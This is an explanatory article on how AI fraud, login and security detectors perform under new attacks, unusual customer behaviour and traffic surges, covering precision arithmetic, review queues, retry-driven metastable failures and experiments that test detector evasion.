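# How AI in fraud detection, access control and security holds up under attack, unusual behaviour and traffic surges

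## Background: what AI does in fraud, access and security systems

Banks, websites and security teams use AI models to separate hostile events from legitimate ones. One model estimates whether a thief is using a payment card, another whether the face in front of a camera belongs to the account holder, and others sort web traffic, files and email similarly. Most of these models are classifiers, programs that engineers fit to past examples and that give each new case a numerical score. Other software then compares the score with a cut-off and acts on the result. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) treat the model as one component in a larger system of sensors, data stores and software. Problems can start in any of these parts. For example, an oversized input file for a bot-detection model brought down much of the network of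 Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company (Cloudflare, 2025).

### One card payment from start to finish

Suppose a cardholder buys headphones for €180 from an online shop. The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds (Visa, 2026). The raw data in the request are the amount, time, merchant, country and card number.

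The first checks on a card payment don't need AI. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, software confirms that the card is active and that the purchase fits the balance and the spending limit. It then applies blocking rules that investigators have written, such as one that refuses any internet payment through an unsecured site.

Raw payment data reveal little about fraud, since a €180 charge for headphones looks the same whoever pays. Fraud shows up as a break with the cardholder's habits, so the software computes features, quantities that put the payment in context. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, started with 30 raw fields per payment and added 13 computed features, such as the total spent in the same country over the past 24 hours. Visa says it uses more than 500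 attributes, with two years of history for each account.

The model turns the features into a score. Its developers fit it to a table of past payments, each labelled 0 for genuine or 1 for fraudulent, as the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* explains. A check that runs while the customer waits has about a hundred milliseconds, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so it relies on simple rules and models. A slower model with more information can examine the same payment after it has gone through, to determine whether to block the card before the next one.

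The system then compares the score with a threshold. The payment company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99, according to its guide for merchants, *Transaction risk prevention*. By default, it blocks payments that score 75 or above and allows those that score from 65 to 74, though merchants on some plans can have a person review the latter. If the headphones order scores 68, the shop receives its authorisation and an employee can look at the order before posting it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the general scheme using two cut-offs, L and H. The system approves a payment if its score is at most L, blocks it if the score is at least H, and sends everything in between to an analyst.

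Analysts investigate fraud alerts by calling cardholders and looking through recent purchases, then mark each alert as genuine or fraudulent. The Fraud Detection Handbook warns that they can check only a few alerts a day and may ignore the rest if too many prove false. When analysts run out of time, banks drop the remaining alerts or move them to a backlog, according to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020).

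Confirmation that a payment was fraudulent often arrives days or weeks later, a problem known as delayed labels. On one real system, Nguyen and colleagues found that 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Some cardholders notice much later. According to the payment company Adyen, they generally have 120 days to dispute a payment, and 540 in some Visa and Mastercard cases. If fraudsters find a gap on Monday, that day's losses may look normal until the following week.

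Labels are selective as well as late. An approved fraud eventually produces a complaint, but a blocked payment produces no dispute, so an honest customer whom the model turns away may leave no trace in the data. Operators get round this by sampling. Analysts also review some payments at random, whatever their score, to find fraud patterns the model misses, as the *FAA Framework* (2025) notes. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its errors. Operators use the findings to create new rules and training data.

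### The same chain in other systems

Login checks, face checks and security filters differ in their data, but the steps are the same.

| System | What the software measures | What the score estimates | Action | How the correct answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login check | Device, location, hour, recent failed attempts | Chance that an intruder is logging in | Admit, ask for a second proof, refuse | The owner reports a takeover |
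| Face check | Numerical summaries of two images | Similarity of the two faces | Admit, refuse, call a member of staff | A refused customer complains; a successful impostor may never surface |
| Bot filter | Traits of each web request | Chance that a program sent it | Serve, challenge, block | The site owner finds abuse, or hears from customers who cannot get in |
| Malware detector | A file's code and its behaviour when run | Chance that the file is hostile | Allow or quarantine | Analysts take the file apart |
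| Email filter | Sender's reputation, age of the domain, links, wording | Chance that the message is hostile | Deliver, mark as junk, hold | The recipient reports it |

Different organisations may control different steps. Cloudflare computes a bot score for every request that crosses its network, and its customers write the rules for handling requests based on that score. A wrong score therefore harms only the sites whose rules use it. Cloudflare also replaces the scoring model's list of features every few minutes because bot operators change their methods quickly.

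### Counting the errors

Fraud is rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts card fraud in 2024 at 0.033% of the value of card payments. By number, it was 0.016% of payments in the first half of the year and 0.014% in the second, or about 150 frauds per million payments. A hypothetical detector might flag 120 of those 150 frauds, along with 1,000 of the 999,850 honest payments.

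Recall is the share of real frauds the detector flags, here 120 out of 150, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real frauds, here 120 out of 1,120, or about 11%. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.985% of the time.

If a bank moves the threshold to block more payments, it stops more fraud but also blocks more honest customers, as Stripe tells the card issuers that use its scores. The check that runs while the customer waits usually favours precision over recall, so it leaves much of the fraud for the slower check afterwards.

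### Three stresses, and where they strike

An attack counts as new when the model's training data held no labelled example of it. New attacks target the model's features and score. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses an input so that the detector scores a hostile event as legitimate. For example, a thief may keep purchases small, local and at ordinary hours so that the computed features look normal. Academic versions often calculate which tiny changes to the input will move the score most. Smith and Ingram doubt that real attackers work this way, and argue that an intruder with access to the surrounding software can often achieve the same result more easily. They add that such an intruder may want to slow the system down or flood it with false positives, which would delay responses and burden analysts.

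Unusual but honest behaviour also changes the features, and it causes false positives when it pushes a legitimate event's score past the threshold. A traveller's first purchase abroad may well raise an alert because it matches none of the habits on file. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a few more purchases in the same area would dispel the suspicion, but a check that runs during the first payment must finish before those purchases happen.

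A traffic surge increases the number of events without changing the events themselves. It strains the parts of the system with fixed capacity, first the computers that must return a score in time and then the human reviewers. Visa reports that its system can score 65,000 payments a second, but no bank can greatly expand its team of investigators in an afternoon. Operators may deliberately refuse some requests so that the rest get an answer in time, which engineers call load shedding. Some overloads persist after the surge has passed, a condition known as metastable failure.

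Attacks and traffic surges can coincide. Criminals who use automated tools to test stolen or guessed card numbers often do so more around the holidays, when online shopping surges, according to Axios' *Minute by minute*, a Visa-sponsored text that promotes a Visa product. If so, analysts have more flagged purchases from honest shoppers to review at the same time as attacks increase.

Over longer periods, such changes become drift. In covariate drift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers stays the same, as when a bank gains many customers who travel for work and foreign purchases become common in its data. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. In European payments, for example, EBA (2025) reports a rise in frauds that manipulate the payer, and these accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the joint figures for 2024. A transfer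 that the account's owner makes from their usual phone is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it once was, and a model fitted to older data will score its fraud risk too low.

*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) uses "concept drift" for any change over time in a model's data. The narrower sense, a change in how inputs relate to labels, is worth keeping because an operator can detect covariate drift from the inputs alone, but needs labels, which arrive late, to confirm concept drift.

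### Robustness and resilience, outage and silent degradation

NIST, the US standards institute, calls a system robust if it keeps performing equally well when conditions vary. The less a detector's accuracy falls when its inputs change or someone manipulates them, the more robust it is. Resilience is a property of the whole service. Drawing on several NIST definitions, Eigner and colleagues define it as the ability to withstand disruption, keep essential functions going even in a degraded state, and recover in time.

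A model can be good without the service that uses it being resilient, and vice versa. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a firm whose model is accurate, fair and well documented, but comes from a single outside supplier, with no rehearsed way to carry on if the supplier fails. Conversely, a service can be resilient with a mediocre model if staff notice errors early and switch to a simpler fallback, such as fixed rules or human review. British financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption they can accept, for each important service and to stay within it.

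Firms have usually expressed that tolerance as a length of outage. An outage is easy to recognise because requests time out or return errors. The operator must then choose what happens to events the system can't check. A fail-open system lets them through. According to Stripe's documentation, for example, a payment that it can't score because of an error is labelled "unknown risk" and authorised. A fail-closed system blocks them, as when a login page rejects every user while its face-matching server is down.

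Silent degradation is harder to see, because the system still answers on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. Shelby gives the example of a lending model at a firm that starts serving a new group of customers. The model scores every application promptly and every availability reading stays normal, but its decisions grow steadily less accurate for the new applicants. Shelby adds that a drifting payment monitor can fail open or closed without an outage. If its scores fall across the board, it lets fraud through, and if they rise, it blocks honest customers.

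Watching the inputs more closely helps only up to a limit, which Deng makes exact. Everything a bank has on record at a given moment, including all payments, all scores and every label that has arrived, is consistent with every recently approved but unlabelled payment being honest, and also with every one being fraudulent. No calculation on those records can therefore guarantee any upper limit below 100% on the current error rate among those payments. It is far-fetched that all of them are fraudulent, but ruling that out requires an assumption about how fast fraud can change. Deng's method makes the assumption explicit. It uses labels from randomly chosen payments and adds an allowance equal to the assumed rate of change multiplied by the labels' average age. If the fraud share among approved payments could rise by 0.001 percentage points a day, labels averaging 40 days old would add 0.04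 points, more than twice the share of European card payments, by number, that are fraudulent.

### What "often" would have to mean

Showing that deployed AI often fails under stress requires a failure rate, which means counting both the failures and the systems, or hours, in which a failure could have occurred. Forty failures in a year would be alarming if there were 100 services, but not if there were 100,000. Showing that AI is to blame also requires the same two counts for comparable systems that don't use AI.

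The imaginary detector above wrongly flags 1,000 honest payments in every million even when it is working normally, so someone has to decide in advance how far recall may fall, or false positives rise, before the service counts as failed. Public databases go by harm instead. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database records any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, while the OECD's monitor lists events that led to harm separately from those that plausibly could. Both draw mostly on news articles. Such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, limits that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. For fraud and security systems, they probably also over-represent outages, because thousands of people notice an outage within minutes, while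 a fall in recall shows up as disputes scattered over months.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events involving AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They state that the records cannot be used to calculate failure rates because nobody knows how many agents were running. Shares within the registry also depend on which sources are included. Real harm occurred in 81 of the 336 cases in which a generative system acted (24%), but the share rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are excluded. The registry covers generative systems and machines such as robots, so it leaves out most conventional fraud classifiers.

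Better reporting would solve only part of this. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses (failures that someone catches before they take effect) and cites aviation's confidential reporting scheme as a mature example. But Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which runs the scheme, warns that its reports cannot show how often such events happen. *Quantifying Automation Risk* concludes that the most direct source of the missing denominators is audit data from the organisations that run the systems.

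Comparing AI with systems that don't use it matters because the older methods have the same weakness. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, hand-written scoring rules catch only the frauds that investigators have already discovered. An attack that is new to the model will therefore often be new to the rules as well. A fair test would run both on the same traffic and count calm and stressed hours separately. Banks may well use AI where attacks are heaviest, and a raw comparison would then make the model look worse because its task was harder.

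## What probability and queueing theory predict

Even without failure counts, anyone who knows a detector's error rates, traffic and review capacity can use mostly simple arithmetic to calculate how it should perform under stress and roughly how large its failures could be.

### Why most alerts are false

The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged only one legitimate payment in a thousand, yet about 89% of its alerts were false. Legitimate payments outnumber frauds so heavily that even this small error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. Overlooking this imbalance when judging a test by its accuracy is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* is the classic treatment in computer security and concerns software that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in.

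Axelsson starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 would be sick, and 99 of them would test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 would also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If p is the hostile share of all events, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

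precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

or, in a form that is easier to use,

real alerts / false alerts = p/(1 − p) × R/F.

Raising recall from 90% to a perfect 100% improves this ratio by only a ninth, while halving the false positive rate doubles it.

Axelsson applies the rule to an imagined office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of the alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real even with perfect recall.

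Axelsson expects staff to ignore such a system. This prediction is based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, not on the theorem. The studies suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half its warnings are false, but nobody had run such experiments with security staff. Axelsson also guessed the number of intrusions, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of the paper, calls for measurements to replace the guess. By number, card fraud in Europe is about eight times as common as the hostile events in this example, which improves precision, but honest payments still vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

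### One bank under three stresses

When the base rate of fraud is low, most of the alerts a review team receives can be false. On a calm day, a hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 900 frauds and 4,995 honest payments. Only about 15% of the 5,895 alerts are fraud, which is the model's precision. The reviewers can handle 6,500 alerts a day, so they check every alert and, if they make no mistakes, stop 90% of the fraud.

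Suppose the number of payments doubles, the false positive rate doubles because customers behave unusually, or recall drops to 60% because fraudsters find a new method. The reviewers take alerts in random order, and they don't stop a fraud if they don't reach its alert that day.

| Conditions | Frauds | Alerts | Precision | Alerts reviewed | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1,000 | 5,895 | 15% | 100% | 900 (90%) |
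| Doubled volume | 2,000 | 11,790 | 15% | 55% | 992 (50%) |
| Doubled false positive rate | 1,000 | 10,890 | 8% | 60% | 537 (54%) |
| Recall of 60% | 1,000 | 5,595 | 11% | 100% | 600 (60%) |
| All three | 2,000 | 21,180 | 6% | 31% | 368 (18%) |

Under normal conditions, 100 frauds a day get through. When all three stresses occur together, 1,632 do, although the system would still catch at least about half the fraud under any one of them alone.

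When the three stresses come together, their losses nearly multiply. Once the reviewers are at capacity, the share of fraud they catch is recall times their capacity divided by the number of alerts. Nearly all alerts are false, so their number is close to the volume of payments times the false positive rate. The share caught is therefore roughly proportional to recall and inversely proportional to both volume and the false positive rate. Multiplying the three separate reductions would give a share of about 20%. The true figure is a little lower, mainly because the bank's spare capacity of 605 alerts reduces the effect of each stress that comes alone, but can be used only once when they come together.

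Either a 10% rise in volume or a rise in the false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.56% would use up that margin.

A fall in recall is the hardest of the three to notice. Reviewers have slightly less work, because alerts fall from 5,895 to 5,595. Checking the payments that the model let through wouldn't reveal much either, because the honest share only drops from 99.99% to 99.96%, even though the frauds among them quadruple from 100 to 400. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When hostile events are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the detector's recall.

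The bank could catch more fraud by reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first. The model never flags more than 1,800 frauds in a day, so if frauds always scored above honest payments, the reviewers would reach every flagged fraud. The catch would return to 90% under doubled volume or a doubled false positive rate. With all three stresses it would reach only 60%, because reviewers don't see frauds that the model hasn't flagged. Real scores overlap, so the actual catch would be lower than these figures. Reviewing by score can even reduce the catch when fraudsters have learned to keep their scores low. Frauds that barely cross the threshold go to the bottom of the list, and with 19,980 false alerts above them, the reviewers might not reach any.

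If the bank automatically declines every flagged payment, the number of reviewers no longer limits how much fraud it catches. The share caught equals the model's recall, 90% or 60%, however many alerts there are. But the bank also turns away every honest customer the model flags, 4,995 on a calm day and 19,980 under all three stresses. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for intrusion alarms: acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a solution. Waiting is harder with a payment, since the shop needs an answer within seconds.

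Keeping unreviewed alerts for the next day would help a little. A single day of doubled volume leaves 5,290 of them, and the team can review only 605 extra alerts on a calm day. Catching up would therefore take almost nine days, during which a thief can use a stolen card again.

### Delay near full capacity

Computers that score payments build up backlogs in the same way, only faster. The simplest model of a queue has one server. Requests arrive at random and independently, and the time needed to serve each one varies randomly according to an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. If the server can keep up on average, then

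mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

The average time a request spends waiting and being served depends on the gap between the arrival rate and the service rate. As arrivals increase, this time grows slowly at first and then very fast. A server that can handle 100 requests a second completes a request in 10 ms on average when there is no queue. The average rises to 25 ms at 60 arrivals a second, 200 ms at 95, and one second at 99.

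Averages understate the problem for a service with a deadline, because some requests wait much longer than the mean. Jain's lecture notes on queueing (2015) give the formula for any percentile. The slowest tenth of requests take at least 2.3 times the mean. The last column below uses a deadline of 100 ms, about the time available for a fraud check while the customer waits.

| Arrivals per second | Mean time | Slowest tenth take at least | Share over 100 ms |
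|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 ms | 58 ms | 2% |
| 80 | 50 ms | 115 ms | 14% |
| 90 | 100 ms | 230 ms | 37% |
| 95 | 200 ms | 461 ms | 61% |
| 99 | 1 s | 2.3 s | 90% |

To answer 99% of requests within 100 ms, this server could accept only about 54 a second, little more than half its capacity.

The effect of a late score depends on the fallback rule. Under a fail-open rule, a payment whose score arrives too late goes through unchecked. At 95 arrivals a second, 61% of payments would not get a score in time, so a model with 90% recall would catch only about 35% of fraud. Its accuracy, measured on the scores it returns, would still look normal. Under a fail-closed rule, the same delay would turn away 61% of customers.

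Real scoring services usually have many servers, and a model may take nearly the same time to score each payment. Both shorten waits, while bursts of arrivals lengthen them. The table's exact figures therefore won't apply to a particular bank, but waits will still rise steeply near full capacity.

### How retries keep an overload going

The formula assumes that clients wait as long as it takes to get a response. In practice, client software gives up after a set time, the timeout, and often sends the request again. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) works out the effect for a server that runs a language model. Requests arrive at 0.6 of the server's capacity, and the client makes up to four attempts at each. The server can handle this load if every first attempt succeeds. If every attempt times out, each request turns into four, and the load rises to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity.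 The server can then finish less than half of what it receives, so attempts keep timing out.

Both conditions sustain themselves, and the tipping point between them is easy to estimate. If each attempt fails with probability f and a request is tried at most four times, it needs 1 + f + f² + f³ attempts on average. When first attempts alone use 60% of the server's capacity, retries push the total past capacity once f is above about 42%. Retries can overload the server in this way whenever first attempts use more than a quarter of its capacity.

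A surge can push the server past the tipping point. In Zhang and Wang's example, requests arrive for 107 seconds at 2.7 times capacity. The excess of 1.7 leaves a backlog that would take about 182 seconds to clear at full speed. Clients wait only 120 seconds, so those who join at the end of the surge will time out. Without retries, the load returns to 0.6 of capacity, and the server uses the remaining 0.4 to clear the backlog in about 455 seconds. Retries can exceed that spare capacity, as they did when Zhang and Wang ran the test on a real server.

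*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of collapse. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines it using three states. In a stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload. In a vulnerable state, the load is higher and the system copes as long as nothing disturbs it. A trigger, such as a surge, can then start a sustaining effect, such as retries, that pushes the system into the metastable state, where it stays overloaded and does almost no useful work even after the trigger has gone.

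Operators often choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. A fraud model that looks up each cardholder's history through a cache would have the same risk.

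Huang and colleagues also broadened the theory to include triggers that either raise the load or cut capacity, as when a faulty update slows the servers. The sustaining effect can likewise add work or keep capacity low. They also found that vulnerability is a matter of degree, because whether a system enters sustained overload depends on how close it already is to that point, how large the trigger is and how long it lasts.

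In a blog post, Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but objected that people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Researchers have since tried to turn descriptions of these problems into calculations engineers can do.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, show that the simple queue described above can't fail in this way, because its backlog shrinks when requests arrive more slowly than they are served and grows when they arrive faster. Retries make such a failure possible. To model them, Alvaro and colleagues track both the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting for another attempt, and calculate where the system is likely to move next. They find that the system tends to settle in one of two states, with either a short queue or a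 full one. A system is metastable if it settles into one of these states quickly but takes far longer to move between them.

In the main example from Alvaro and colleagues, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients time out after 9 seconds and retry three times. A surge to 20 requests a second fills the queue to about 100, so the wait reaches 10 seconds, longer than the timeout. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended. Limiting arrivals to 8 a second let it drain quickly. Alvaro and colleagues also proved that the full queue in their model always drains eventually, though this may take far too long for anyone who depends on the service.

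A server that normally runs at half capacity can still fail to recover from a traffic surge. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5, from clients that timed out after 5 seconds and retried five times. After ten minutes at 15 requests a second, the server did not recover if its queue could hold 150 requests, but did if it could hold only 35. The last of 150 requests waits about 15 seconds, by which time its client has given up, while the last of 35 waits 3.5 seconds and gets a useful answer. By the same reasoning, a fraud check with a capacity of 100 requests a second and a deadline of 100 ms gains nothing from a queue of more than ten.

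These predictions come from simplified models. When Isaacs and colleagues ran a dummy service on real cloud machines, the collapse appeared again, but the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. They consider the predictions of little practical value until an engineer confirms them by stress-testing the actual service.

Metastability seems to require a feedback loop. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of simple systems, a metastable state requires at least one quantity that depends on its own earlier values. In the paper's smallest example, a server clears three requests per round and a full queue of ten generates three retries per round, so the queue never drains, even if clients send no new requests. But a loop alone isn't enough, since an ordinary queue's length also depends on its length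 a moment earlier.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, attribute metastable failures to how components interact. They define a metastable fault as a cycle of components that would each settle down on their own but can keep disturbing one another. In a retry storm, for example, the client retries because answers are late, and the server is late because it spends time on retries, some for requests it has already answered. Such a fault is necessary for a metastable failure but doesn't always lead to one, because the order of work matters. In their model, a server with a capacity of 35 requests per step and a normal load of 30 could stay stuck if it served requests and retries in order of arrival. Serving original requests first could prevent this. They therefore criticise the load-and-capacity account of Huang and colleagues for describing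 symptoms, and point to a gaming platform where the same kind of loop made the number of active servers swing up and down. For a retry storm, however, both accounts imply that spare capacity in normal times doesn't ensure recovery.

### Opponents who adapt

The calculations so far take recall as given. A bank estimates it by running the model on labelled past payments. The estimate holds for next month only if next month's frauds resemble the past ones. Most statistical guarantees for machine learning depend on the same assumption.

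Suppose the invented bank's model catches 95% of purchases with stolen card details but only 45% of cases in which a fraudster talks the cardholder into paying. If nine frauds in ten use stolen details, overall recall is 90%. If fraudsters change tactics until seven in ten frauds involve persuading the cardholder, recall falls to 60%, and if they all switch, it falls to 45%. Retesting the unchanged model on the old payments would still give 90%.

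Random changes in the mix of frauds would sometimes raise recall and sometimes lower it. But fraudsters can see which of their payments go through, so they tend to move towards whatever the model misses. In the long run, average recall on past methods matters less than recall on the method the model catches least often, among those practical for fraudsters. The effort of switching methods gives the bank some protection, because persuading a cardholder is harder than typing in a stolen number and some criminals won't bother.

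Detectors that look for anything unusual also have this problem. Axelsson notes that they could catch attacks nobody has seen before, but an attacker may gradually train such a system to treat hostile activity as normal. In the 1999 version, Axelsson also doubts the low false alarm rates that some detectors had achieved in tests, because their developers had received training data very similar to the test data. Such a test mostly measures how well a detector performs when conditions don't change.

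Attackers can also choose when to strike. Axelsson recalls old advice to burglars to get round the alarm system during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are less likely to react if it goes off. If each of the three stresses on the invented bank occurred independently on one day in 20, all three would coincide on one day in 8,000, or about once in 22 years. But if unusual purchases come with the holiday rush and fraudsters wait for it, all three could coincide on most of the busy days, perhaps 18 times a year.

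### How often real systems get there

These formulas don't include how often surges, new fraud methods or badly set timeouts occur. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies and identified 21 metastable failures, though some reports had so little detail that they could only call the case plausible. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. At Amazon Web Services, metastable failures caused at least four of 15 major outages in a decade.

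Those numbers prove that the mechanism occurs outside simulations, and suggest that it accounts for a good part of the worst outages. Like the incident databases described earlier, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The cases also come from online services in general, so they don't show whether services that use AI are more exposed. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon Web Services, call metastable failures rare and say that ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud.

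A bank could work out how much stress its fraud detection can take by putting its own volume, error rates and review capacity into the calculation above. An outsider would need those figures for the bank's busiest days and the number of such days a year.

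## Experiments with attacks the detector has not seen

The fall in the invented bank's recall from 90% to 60% was an assumption. Laboratory experiments measure how far recall falls when an attack is new. In some, researchers alter hostile inputs until the detector accepts them. In others, they leave the attacks unchanged but train the detector on older attacks, or on one network's traffic, and test it on newer attacks or traffic from other networks.

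### Why image attacks fit payments badly

Most research on evasion attacks concerns image recognition, where the attacker changes a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change would affect the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's answers and typically sends it many trial pictures.

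Card thieves have less freedom. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out that a payment can't have a negative amount and that many features summarise the account's past, which a thief can't rewrite. According to Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, a thief seldom knows that past, because seeing it would usually take malware on the victim's device. The thief also can't practise, because every trial is a real payment, and the thief may lose the use of the card if one is refused. But the fraud doesn't have to look natural to a person, because analysts see only the few most suspicious payments.

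Because fraud is rare, labelled examples of it are hard to get, which makes it difficult for an attacker to build a copy of the bank's model to practise on. But rarity also means that almost any leaked sample of payments consists mainly of genuine ones. A thief can imitate these, a tactic researchers call mimicry.

### An attack that learns by trial and error

FRAUD-RLA is a program that learns by trial and error to get fraudulent payments past a detector. It chooses values for the features a thief could set, such as the amount, submits the payment and earns a reward if the detector accepts it. Over many attempts, it shifts towards choices the detector accepts. It has access to the kinds of features the detector uses, but not to the model's weights. In the harder tests, it also can't read or set the features computed from the card's and the shop's histories.

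Lunghi and colleagues tested it on artificial payments and on 250,000 real ones that European cardholders made in September 2013. Each detector combined a rule that refused extreme values with either a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or a neural network. For comparison, they ran mimicry attacks, which fitted a simple statistical distribution to genuine payments and drew new payments from it. The table shows the share of frauds that got through.

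| Payments and model | Features out of the attacker's reach | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 tries | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 tries | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, forest | None | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Artificial, forest | Card and shop histories | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Artificial, network | None | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Artificial, network | Card and shop histories | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, forest | Three-quarters | 46% | 64% | 34% |
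| Real, network | Three-quarters | 88% | 96% | 26% |

On the artificial payments, the two models had almost the same recall for ordinary frauds, 82% for the forest and 81% for the network, so a bank choosing between them on past data would have had no reason to prefer either. When the attacker had no access to the histories, the attack got 97% of frauds past the network and only 28% past the forest. The forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds even without the attack.

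Several conditions favoured the attacker. The detector never changed during the attack, and the program treated each attempt as a separate problem, so a run of refusals at one shop didn't make the next payment there look more suspicious. Few thieves could make 4,000 attempts at a success rate of 28%, because 2,880 would fail and they might lose a card each time. But 240 of the first 300 frauds got past the neural network.

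The experiment provides little evidence about how the detector would affect honest customers, because half the payments in each dataset were fraudulent. The real payments also had scrambled features, and the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could set. The 64% and 96% figures therefore aren't based on the fields that a thief could actually fill in.

### Attacks that produce possible records

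An altered record may fool a model but be impossible, like a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) built a white-box attack that avoids such records. It first finds rules that nearly all entries in a database obey. It then looks for small changes to a few fields that fool the model, to limit the attacker's effort, and adjusts the altered record to fit the rules.

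They tested it on neural networks that recognised phishing pages, predicted who would buy a bank's product or estimated income, but not on payment models. The phishing model classified 94.7% of ordinary pages correctly. Of the altered records, 87.6% fooled it while obeying a set of rules from earlier research, compared with 67.1% for the best rival attack tested. But those rules were lenient. On the bank data, they caught only about 8% of the violations the researchers planted.

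Ben-Tov and colleagues then took 11 real phishing pages and tried to build the altered versions by hand. They succeeded with up to 55%, or about six pages. Eleven pages are too few for a reliable rate, but in this trial many attacks designed on a table of numbers could not be turned into working web pages. Adding the rules from their own database search didn't help here, and changing as few fields as possible worked just as well.

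*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attacks on fraud models work when they must produce valid payments and can change only the fields a fraudster controls. The measure was PR-AUC, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a model ranks frauds above honest payments. On IEEE-CIS, a public set of online payments, an unrestricted white-box attack cut a neural network's score from 0.433 to 0.075, but none of the altered payments were valid. Under the limits, the score fell only to 0.412, and the attack changed an average of 4.3 decisions out of about 11,800 test payments.

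A model that predicts loan defaults fared much worse. When Zeng and colleagues' attack followed the rules from the start and changed only fields that borrowers control, it succeeded 2,832 times. When they instead ran the unrestricted attack and then discarded invalid applications, an average of only 3.7 successes remained, which made the model look safe. Borrowers supply much of the information the model relies on, such as income and loan amount, whereas the online-payment model relies more on data that fraudsters can't change.

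These results come from neural networks. Zeng and colleagues note that banks commonly use boosted decision trees, whose gradients an attacker can't compute. A black-box attack reduced one such model's score on IEEE-CIS to 0.037, but that attack could change any field. The benchmark has no test for trees that is as realistic as its tests for neural networks.

### Malware that appeared later

Malware researchers have long tested detectors by shuffling their files and setting some aside for the test. The detector may then train on programs newer than those in the test, which could never happen in use. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues explain in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) that TESSERACT, a method for testing Android malware detectors, prevents this by requiring training apps to be older than test apps. Malicious and harmless apps must also come from the same periods, and about a tenth of the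 test apps should be malicious.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied a time-ordered test to more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back one month of each year to measure a baseline score. The table shows results for the detector with the best baseline score. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 100% is perfect.

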